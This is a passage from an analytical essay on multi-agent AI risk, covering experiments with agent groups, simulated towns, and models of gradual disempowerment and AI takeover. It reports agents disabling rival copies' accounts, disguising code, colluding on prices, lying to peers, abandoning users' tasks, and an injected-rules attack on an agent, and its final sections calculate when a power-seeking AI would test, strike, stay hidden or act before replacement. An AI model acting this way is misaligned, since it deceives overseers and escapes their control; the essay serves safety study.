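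With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the coordinated agents used about 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. Roughly half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not told to look.

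| Mythos Preview | Flaws | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Coordinated agents, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinated agents, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when they search the same area. The last row may be unfair to the coordinated agents, because it includes the tokens they spent searching elsewhere. Much of their advantage seems to have come from being free to choose where to search, though they also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone.

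The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination than Anthropic's search for flaws did. An attacker often has to complete several steps in a row, and the Hugging Face agents could use methods that other agents had discovered. In Anthropic's search, an agent that missed a flaw in one file did not hinder work on other files.

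Agents did worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

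### Alike without being united

To test how well agents pool information, Anthropic gave groups of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The agents had a common goal and could talk freely. Suppose all four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Together they know four points for B and three for A, but an agent that considers only what everyone knows will prefer A. In Anthropic's tests, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36%.

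They were much better at fixing prices. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market where all sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

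In theory, a price agreement is harder to keep with more sellers. Suppose n sellers divide the profit equally. One that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and then earns nothing in the price war that follows. If δ is the probability of another round, keeping to the agreement is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, δ must be at least 2/3, and with eight, at least 7/8. This supports Drexler's view that larger groups collude less easily. But the matched prices show that stopping agents from messaging each other may not be enough, because they can coordinate through anything they can all see.

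The agents often behaved alike without any strategic reason. In one run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system all flooded it with requests, so only 117 of 2.4 million jobs got through. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off. Similar reasoning made the agents easier to predict, but it did not make them consider what would happen when every copy reasoned the same way.

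### When copies have different instructions

Anthropic also gave three copies of one model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

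The researchers ran 120 such conflicts for each model. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Between copies of Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others. Many agents that made peace removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

In several runs, however, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter by themselves. They held a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour it. These agreements partly resembled the deals Yudkowsky fears, since two of the three users had not approved them. But the copies had to negotiate because they did not start as one actor, and they reached agreement by giving up goals that people had given them.

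In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to mislead or break six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case an outside researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a few lines about a holiday on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. This was enough to make Ash send a manipulative email to Flux, another agent running on the same model. Ash also passed the document to a third agent without being asked.

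Sometimes the agents could not tell how many of them there were. Flux read its own messages, concluded that a second copy of itself had written them, and posted its source code publicly to compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. When a researcher told Flux and Ash to keep answering each other, they continued for at least nine days and began to design a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked.

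The agents also helped each other. One of the Claude agents taught the other to download research papers. Its first instructions failed because the two ran on differently configured machines, so they had to work out the differences before they could solve the problem. Another time, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and they agreed on a joint safety policy. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can occur, not to measure how often they do, so we cannot tell from their cases whether agents are more likely to help or harm each other.

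### Simulated towns

Emergence AI has studied larger groups over longer periods, but the company has an interest in the result. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that Emergence builds agents for businesses, along with the software that coordinates them, and that its chief executive uses the findings to argue for an additional safety layer based on mathematical proof.

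*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents that had to manage energy and money and could vote on laws. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town mixed all four models. Each simulation lasted 15 days.

| Town | Agents left | Crime | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 98% of 332 votes in favour |
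| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate activity, some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose fast | Few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | Most votes, close to deadlock |

Copies of Claude agreed far more often than the mixed group did, but they were not always honest with each other. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which agents asked others for credits and claimed to have none left, although records showed that they still had some. These copies could gain by defecting, and some did. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns show that agents sharing a model may not even cooperate enough to survive.

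Agents also behaved differently depending on which other agents were in their town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town, while Claude agents broke no rules among themselves but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed town. These figures come from one run of each town with very few agents, although Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes. If the effect is real, an experimenter who tested a copy of an AI in isolation might misjudge how it would act among others.

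In September Emergence reported on eight more towns, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture. According to Inc. Russia, the agents in a town of Claude Opus 4.8 decided, without instructions, that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. They kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban. When the researchers blocked outside contact, the agents took a collective vow of silence, and the number of messages between them fell by about 81%.

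For a time these agents apparently shared a goal and information, and none seems to have had a reason to defect, so they probably came closer to being one actor than any other group in these studies. But copies of the same model were bad at checking what they were told. When the agents in every town received a fake memo saying that lawmakers planned to shut down their world, none checked it before starting to act. The agents in the Claude town took two days to refute it publicly.

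Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in the September study also developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. A private language could help a group share information while making it harder for people or other AIs to notice what the group was doing.

### What similar models change

Current AI systems can converge on the same action without agreeing to it, and they can coordinate badly even when they share a goal. Their poor coordination may not last, since Mythos 5 was much better than older models at pooling information and ending conflicts. For now, a power-seeking AI could not assume that copies of itself would follow its plan, especially if they had different instructions.

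It could, however, test a copy of another system, as described earlier, to learn about the thousands of agents that ran on the same model. This weakens step 3 of the argument from experiment when most of the other actors are AIs. It also weakens Kraus's hope that billions of capable agents would stand in the way of any one of them. If those agents ran on only five models, a new deception that worked on one copy would probably work on most other copies of the same model, and the billions of agents might provide little more protection than five independent ones.

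## Models of AI risk without a single optimiser

Step 5 of the argument from experiment is that the outcome depends on many actors, so models of AI risk that assume a single optimiser are misleading. Anyone who accepts this step needs another account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Several writers have proposed such accounts, and in most of them no actor is trying to take over the world.

### The production web

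The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one such model in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group eats.

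Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who advised Critch on the idea, adds that such processes are easier to explain by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by the choices of particular firms. To understand such a market, one would ask whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators.

Critch's main story begins when several companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster, so competitors must adopt it or fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other, forming a "production web" that needs less and less from the rest of the economy. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms. The firms still sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they harm anyone, and they trade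 too fast for regulators to follow. By the time people agree that the firms threaten human survival, too many depend on them for anyone to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate instead of losing the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose influence. People die out in all three versions, because competition rewards whoever automates next.

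If this is right, there are two ways to intervene. One is to make sure every AI strongly prefers human survival. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure, for example through agreements between firms. Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

Paul Christiano objected that the firms in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. If each firm's AI did what shareholders wanted, it would warn the board about where things were heading, and the shareholders could spend their profits on food and clean water. Critch replied that boards would tell the AI to consult them less often, because consultation slows a firm down. Each board might want all the firms to slow down, but the boards would fail to agree on how.

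Christiano also doubted that looking after people would cost a firm enough to matter. Whether it does depends on how much it slows the firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size and only one pays to keep its work good for people. If that firm grows by 9% a year and the other by 10%, it still makes up about 39% of their combined size after 50 years. If the rates are 10% and 20%, it makes up about 1%. Critch expects the disadvantage to be large early on, when speed matters most, but neither he nor Christiano has measured it.

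### A race that nobody wants

Critch's essay also mentions AI companies that lower their safety standards because any company that keeps them falls behind. A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if every company would prefer caution.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100 points, and each can work carefully or fast. If they work at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works fast, it wins 90% of the time. Each developer that works fast adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, in which both get nothing. The table gives one developer's expected points.

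| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 8 |
| Fast | 72 | 30 |

For example, a fast developer with a careful rival expects 0.9 × 100 × 0.8 = 72 points. Working fast gives each developer a higher expected score whatever the rival does, so both do it. Each then expects 30 points instead of 50, and everyone else faces a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Persuading one developer to be careful would halve the risk, but that developer would lose 22 points, and a third company might take its place in the race. Fining developers more than 22 points for working fast would be more effective, because caution would then be each developer's best choice whether its rival is careful or fast. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 44 points.

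The race also depends on how much the developers mind a catastrophe. So far, they have lost only the prize if one occurs. If each also loses L points, working fast is the better choice only if 0.2 × L is less than 22, that is, if L is below 110. A developer that feared a catastrophe slightly more than it wanted to win would therefore be careful without any fine. But if each developer believes that working fast adds only 5 percentage points of risk, the limit rises to 710, so overconfidence about safety can keep developers racing even if they would hate the result.

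Real competition does not always lower safety standards. Critch cites policy research on industries in which companies competed to be safer, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept releasing models. A company may care about its reputation, its legal liability or the catastrophe itself, which the first version of the game leaves out.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order.

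The model describes what could happen as firms and governments stop needing people. Firms replace workers with cheaper AI, so less income goes to wages and people's spending has less influence on what firms produce. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to keep voters content. If AI also does the work of police and soldiers, protest becomes less effective. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people. Eventually people may be unable to change course, or even to afford land and energy if automated firms outbid them. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

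Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose people direct 90% of economic activity and AI systems direct the other 10%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 15%, people are about 80% richer after 20 years but direct only half of the economy. After 40 years they are more than three times as rich but direct only about 10%, a loss of influence that would not be visible from their incomes alone.

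Kulveit and colleagues argue that a working institution cannot be relied on to correct a failing one. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The policy would solve the economic problem only while the government remained well disposed towards them.

The best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the interviewer Daniel Filan notes that Norway and Australia are democracies despite Norway's oil and Australia's huge mines. Kulveit replies that such countries usually had decent institutions before they had the wealth. If so, present democracies have a better chance of staying answerable to their citizens than the general pattern suggests. But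 an AI-powered state might not need people to staff its army and ministries, as an oil state still does.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" existential risk, which comes from an AI takeover, with "accumulative" risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes accumulative risk as a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's account, these disruptions include manipulation, weak security, mass surveillance and economic instability. The final event might be a cyberattack that a more resilient society would have survived.

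Suppose a country has five safeguards against a large shock, such as backup power, solvent banks and news that people trust. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all five fail together once in 100,000 shocks. Now suppose AI-related problems raise each chance to 50%. All five then fail together once in 32 shocks, more than 3,000 times as often. But a regulator who examined only one safeguard would find that its decline had made joint failure five times as likely, from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, and might reasonably give it low priority. Real safeguards also depend on each other, since banks cannot work for long without electricity, so the true risk could be higher.

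Kasirzadeh's model differs from gradual disempowerment in that people might still hold most of the power the day before the collapse. The model is also less specific, because many combinations of harms could lead to the collapse.

### When agents combine

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a group of agents. For example, one agent may be good at finding suppliers, another at writing contracts and a third at moving money, and together they might be able to run a company even though none of them could alone. If agents can find and hire each other, such a "patchwork" could form without anyone planning it, and safety tests of the individual agents would not reveal what the group could do. Drexler hoped that a large collection of limited services would be a safer alternative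 to a general AI, whereas Tomašev and colleagues think such a collection could become one. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets with audits, a record of each agent's reputation and limited access to the real economy.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify what can go wrong between agents. They distinguish three failure modes.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In simulations, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, while models without the special training failed in two.

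*Conflict*, in the broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In a test called GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best models preserved the resource in only 54% of runs.

*Collusion* is cooperation that other people do not want. After German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations and by 9% across all areas with competition. Researchers had to infer from the prices which stations had adopted the software, but the data come from a real market, while the driving and fishing examples come from simulations.

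Better AI will probably reduce miscoordination, because capable agents with a common goal can tell each other what they are doing. It may not reduce conflict or collusion and could worsen both, since an agent that gains by exploiting others may become better at it.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
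| Information asymmetries | A seller knows that a used car is sound but cannot convince the buyer, so a good deal falls through |
| Network effects | One agent's mistake spreads through many others that rely on it |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep whichever bargaining agent wins most often, even if it wins by threats |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two programs react to each other's prices until a textbook costs $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011 |
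| Commitment and trust | An agent cannot make a believable promise, or cannot withdraw a threat it made by mistake |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker takes over one agent and uses it to reach the rest |

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concludes from cases like these that alignment "does not compose". A group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned, and an aligned group may still do harm once it deals with people and institutions. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for it. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

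Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies show that present safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, a weaker claim but probably a more useful one for anyone deploying agents now. He concludes that society should invest in resilience and continuous monitoring instead of waiting for a complete solution to alignment.

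### The flash crash of 2010

Several of these models rely on ideas from the study of complex systems, and a stock market crash illustrates the main ones. Hammond and colleagues recount how the American market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010. Most prices recovered within the next half hour.

According to the official investigation, a large investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

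This created *feedback*, in which the output of a process becomes part of its input. Resales raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. In a simplified version, let V be the volume in one minute, B the volume that would have occurred without the fund, and m the number of times each contract from the fund changes hands. The volume in the next minute is

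V(next) = B + 0.09 × m × V

If m is 2, volume settles at about 1.2 times B. If m is 10, it settles at 10 times B. But if m is 12, each minute's sales generate more volume than the minute before, so volume grows until the fund runs out of contracts or somebody intervenes. The threshold is 1/0.09, or about 11. A small change in the traders' behaviour would have a dramatic effect when m is close to this threshold, but little effect when m is well below it.

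The crash was also *emergent*. As far as anyone knows, no program had the goal of crashing the market, and testing any one of them in a normal market would have revealed no problem. Later research concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he did not intend to fill. Even if he did contribute, his orders could have such a large effect only because of how the other programs reacted.

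A trading rule ended the fall without changing any trader's goals. When prices threatened to fall too far, the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. This supports Critch's view that changing how agents interact can be more effective than correcting them one by one. But the recovery relied on the exchange being able to stop all trading in a contract at once, and on investors having a fairly good idea of what the shares were worth. Nobody could pause a production web that supplied people's food, and people who had lost influence over several decades would have no similar benchmark for restoring it.

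### Kulveit's interfaces

Jan Kulveit leads a group at Charles University in Prague that is trying to develop a better theory for such models. The group uses the term *alignment interface* for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, the developers and their government, or the government and its citizens. Most research studies one interface at a time and assumes the others can be dealt with later. Kulveit's group expects the interfaces to affect each other strongly. For example, an AI that understood people very well in order to serve its user might also be very good at political persuasion, which would change what the government wanted from AI companies.

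The group's other main idea is *hierarchical agency*, which concerns agents made of smaller agents. In an interview with AXRP, Kulveit counts something as an agent if describing it by its goals is short and useful, so a company and each of its employees can all be agents. Game theory has good mathematics for how two companies compete, but Kulveit thinks nothing comparable exists for how a company and its employees shape each other. A cult shows the difficulty. Its members have lost much of their ability to choose, but comparing their goals with the cult's would reveal no conflict because they approve of what they do.

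This matters for gradual disempowerment because a company could move its decision making from people to AI, one department at a time, and remain the same company. Kulveit thinks companies treat people decently partly because they need people to think for them. If that reason disappears, something else would have to keep the company on good terms with the people inside and outside it. Kulveit does not yet have equations that describe what that would be, so his programme does more to state the problem than to solve it.

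Yudkowsky rejected the approach when the group announced it in 2022. He argued that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that the skills it requires have almost nothing in common with politics. Kulveit attributed the disagreement to their different expectations about AI progress. He argued that if abilities jump suddenly, this interface may determine the outcome before the others matter. If abilities grow continuously, the most powerful AI will remain weaker than the rest of the world, which will fight back against a takeover. Politics will also have become very strange long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

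### What each model recommends

| Model | Who or what must be aligned | What a warning looks like | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single optimiser | The one system able to take over | An AI deceives its developers or copies itself without permission | Aligning, containing or shutting down that system |
| Production web | The AIs that run firms, and the market in which they compete | Firms drop human checks because their rivals have done so | Common rules that make caution affordable |
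| Gradual disempowerment | Economies, states and culture | Wages fall as a share of income, and people make fewer important decisions | Protecting human influence over money, law and force |
| Accumulative risk | Many AI systems and the institutions they affect | Several safeguards weaken at once | Backups, repairs and limits on smaller harms |
| Patchwork AGI | Groups of agents | A group does what none of its members can | Controlled markets, audits and tests of whole groups |

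Some of these measures conflict. Shutting down the leading developer makes sense if its model is about to take over, but in a race it may only let a less careful rival take the lead. Spreading AI among many companies makes a single optimiser less likely but may intensify the competition that drives the production web. An agreement among all the leading developers would ease that competition but could also give a small group a great deal of power.

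Other measures help in several models. An AI that reliably told its users the truth would be less able to plot a takeover, and would also warn a board that was losing control of its firm. The *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how people govern them, which allows for improvement in both.

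### How much depends on experiments

None of these models requires an AI to run an experiment. The developers in the race game know all the payoffs in advance, and firms in the production web adopt software because it saves money. Step 5 of the argument from experiment could therefore be true even if an AI could learn everything it needed by reading. For the same reason, evidence that people are gradually losing influence would not show that steps 1 to 4 are correct.

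The models assume that no single AI takes control before the slower process is complete, which steps 1 to 4 would help to explain. If a system could find a decisive plan in existing data and carry it out within a week, the direction of wages would not matter. An AI that needed years of experiments would leave time for a race or for gradual disempowerment.

The slower process could also make a takeover easier. When firms and governments hand their decisions to AI, it gains authority over money and infrastructure. It also gets practice with real customers, suppliers and officials, which Reed thinks it can get only through deployment. A single optimiser that could not take over today might therefore succeed partway through one of these scenarios.

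### Whether many actors can last

A more fundamental objection is that a world of many powerful AIs may be unstable. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that one actor permanently defeats or absorbs all the others. The chance that this has happened is about 64% after 20 years and 92% after 50. On this view, the multi-agent setting is only a stage on the way to a singleton, and what matters is which agent wins.

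Martín Soto, a researcher who has argued for more work on multi-agent risks, replies that the period before a singleton would still matter even if a singleton were certain. How the actors compete could affect which of them wins and what goals the winner has. A long war might favour an AI that is quick to retaliate, for instance, whereas a negotiated merger might produce a singleton that respects several parties' interests. People who understood these dynamics might be able to slow or steer them. Treaties and inspections could also reduce the yearly risk below 5%.

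Soto concedes that work on multi-agent problems makes a difference only if no single system suddenly takes over, researchers are reasonably good at aligning individual AIs, and intelligent AIs do not solve their coordination problems without help. He puts the probability of the last condition at about 65%, meaning that AIs loyal to different people would not automatically avoid catastrophic conflict. The second condition brings him closer to Yudkowsky than it might seem, because if nobody can align even one AI, better rules for how AIs interact may not save anyone.

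### Testing the models

Some of these models are hard to test. Relative disempowerment looks like prosperity, and a society slowly losing its resilience may appear healthy until a shock arrives. If the models fit both good and bad news, they may have no explanatory value.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption may fail in the conditions they predict. Building advanced chips requires stable electricity, international trade and skilled people. A society whose institutions were failing might lose the ability to build better AI before AI could do the rest of the damage. This problem affects gradual disempowerment less, because the economy continues to grow in that model.

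Soto proposes studying multi-agent risks by experimenting on large populations of AI agents in simulated societies. Researchers could change one thing at a time, such as whether agents can inspect each other's plans, and see whether power becomes more concentrated. He expects difficulties because computing power is expensive, more realistic tests are more dangerous since they need access to the outside world, and results from a small simulation may not hold for a whole economy. Researchers also face the same difficulty as an AI in step 3, since they too are trying to learn about actors that adapt.

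Ordinary statistics could contradict some claims of the gradual disempowerment model. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it remained there while AI took over much of the work people are now paid to do, the model's central mechanism would probably be wrong.

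## Whether a capable AI could still act decisively

If steps 1 to 4 of the argument from experiment are broadly right, a power-seeking AI lacks some of the facts it needs, can get them only through experiments on people, firms and other AIs, and risks discovery with each experiment. But the AI doesn't have to run these experiments. It could act without the facts and accept a lower chance of success, or look for a route to power that requires fewer of those facts.

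### To test or to strike

Imagine an AI with two plans for taking control. Plan A suits a world in which governments react slowly, and plan B suits one in which they react fast. The AI thinks the two worlds are equally likely. Each plan succeeds with probability 0.5 in the world it suits and 0.1 in the other, so if the AI strikes now, either plan gives it a probability of 0.3. A test that showed how governments react would let it pick the right plan, with a probability of 0.5. But there is a probability c that somebody notices the test and stops the AI for good. If it tests first, its overall chance of success is

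0.5 × (1 − c)

This is higher than 0.3 only if c is below 0.4. If each small test carries a 1% risk of discovery, the AI can run about 50 of them before the danger outweighs the benefit.

The test helps only because the AI has a second plan to switch to. If it had only plan A, it would learn from the test whether its chance was 0.5 or 0.1, but its average chance would still be 0.3.

A deadline makes testing less attractive. Suppose there is also a probability r that, before the test ends, the developer replaces the AI with a model that has different goals. The chance of success after a test is then 0.5 × (1 − c) × (1 − r).

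| Chance of replacement during the test | Testing pays if the risk of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 40% or more | Never |

An AI that expects to be replaced soon therefore has a reason to strike early, even at worse odds. This deadline makes people safer if the AI would otherwise have run a test with a 10% risk of discovery and then struck, since its chance of success falls from 45% to 30%, but it creates a new danger if the AI would otherwise have waited indefinitely.

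So far the AI gets nothing unless it takes control. Now suppose it has no deadline and values peaceful cooperation with people 40% as much as control. Striking now is worse for it than cooperating, and testing is worthwhile only if c is below 0.2. If it values cooperation at least 50% as much as control, neither striking now nor testing is worthwhile. People can therefore make an attempt less likely by making cooperation more valuable to an AI and by getting better at detecting tests.

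An AI might improve its odds in at least four ways without running conspicuous tests. It could use only known methods, learn from the work it is permitted to do, choose a plan that tolerates mistakes, or exploit divisions among its opponents.

### Using only known means

In 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a thought experiment about an AI that is smarter and much faster than people, can copy itself and has escaped onto the Internet. Its goal is a world without humans, but it cannot improve itself, develop new technology or control anyone's mind. Instead, it earns money, hires people, gains influence through them and prevents anyone from creating a rival superintelligence. Eventually the people working for it run so much of the world that it can automate what it needs and do without them.

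Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers about each step. Most accepted that the AI could make money and hire people, but they were split on whether it could stop rivals, with 43.7% saying it probably could and 48.6% saying it probably could not. Overall, 34.1% favoured the AI to succeed and 49.1% did not. His followers are an unusual group, so the poll is better evidence of where people disagree than of who is right. Mowshowitz thinks stopping rivals is the crucial step, because other superintelligences could fight back on equal terms. The plan therefore works best if the setting is no longer multi-agent when it begins, so that the AI has no comparable rivals to stop.

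He does not think the AI would need secrecy. He expects people to argue about what to do while firms that profit from the AI defend it, and he doubts anyone could find and shut down every copy. OpenAI did shut down the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, but those models ran on computers it controlled.

Ambitious people rarely take over countries with money and hired help, which is odd if those are enough. Mowshowitz attributes this to people's limited time, poor coordination and fear of retaliation, most of which he thinks would hinder an AI much less. One reader was not satisfied, and thought that anyone who could not fully explain such restraint should distrust their own predictions about AI. Another pointed out that people who seek power soon meet opponents who interfere with their plans. An AI would also meet such opponents and would have to find out who they were.

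Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drops even the assumption that the AI is smarter than people. He argues that AIs of human ability could win by numbers. Suppose training such an AI takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. They could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. These figures are rough guesses about an AI built around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million.

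Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies act together against people and find somewhere to operate where nobody can switch them off. The first assumption looks doubtful for present systems, since copies with different instructions have fought each other. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, where people quickly turn from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that a revolution divides people, while an AI takeover would give them a reason to unite because it would threaten almost everyone.

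A critic on the EA Forum, replying to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, argued that money and hired helpers would be less reliable for an AI than those three suppose. Governments can freeze accounts and blockade territory. Napoleon and other conquerors inspired loyalty partly through their presence and personal achievements, which an AI would lack. An AI that used a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that many people have ruled through figureheads, though he accepted that figureheads sometimes rebel.

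The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in 2023 that people are easiest to persuade when they know and trust the speaker, and that an AI begins with no friends. This objection is weaker now, because AI systems talk to over a billion people a week. But Lee also expects a company to become suspicious if a stranger starts asking its staff oddly specific questions. That would still be an obstacle for an AI that needed information from a particular organisation.

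### Learning on the job

An AI that does only what people ask gives them little reason to investigate it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the ideal strategy for a power-seeking AI might be to do nothing and wait, being helpful and honest in the meantime. People would put it in charge of more and more, and would develop more capable AI on their own. By the time it acted, it might be writing most of the world's software.

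The AI would also learn from its ordinary work while it waited. If a shop asks its AI to try two prices, the AI can experiment on the shop's customers without raising any alarm. For tests like this, c in the earlier calculation is close to zero. But such tests help only if the AI's ordinary work covers the facts it needs, and it would learn little about governments from sales. The AI could learn much more about governments if officials used it to plan for emergencies, because it would then help write the government's response.

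The AI must also keep what it learns, or pass it on to later models that share its goals. In the interview, Rob Wiblin objects that its developer might replace it before it is ready. Karnofsky agrees that this could set a deadline. The AI might then try to influence the training of its successors, and he thinks people should watch for this above all. To succeed, the AI would have to solve a version of its own developers' problem of giving another system particular goals, and take a risk that waiting was supposed to avoid.

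Finally, every copy has to be patient. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing its aims, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. Karnofsky concedes that real AIs may cause trouble even when doing so is foolish, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company to pass a test. So patience is a demanding assumption for AI systems like those of 2026, though it may become easier to satisfy.

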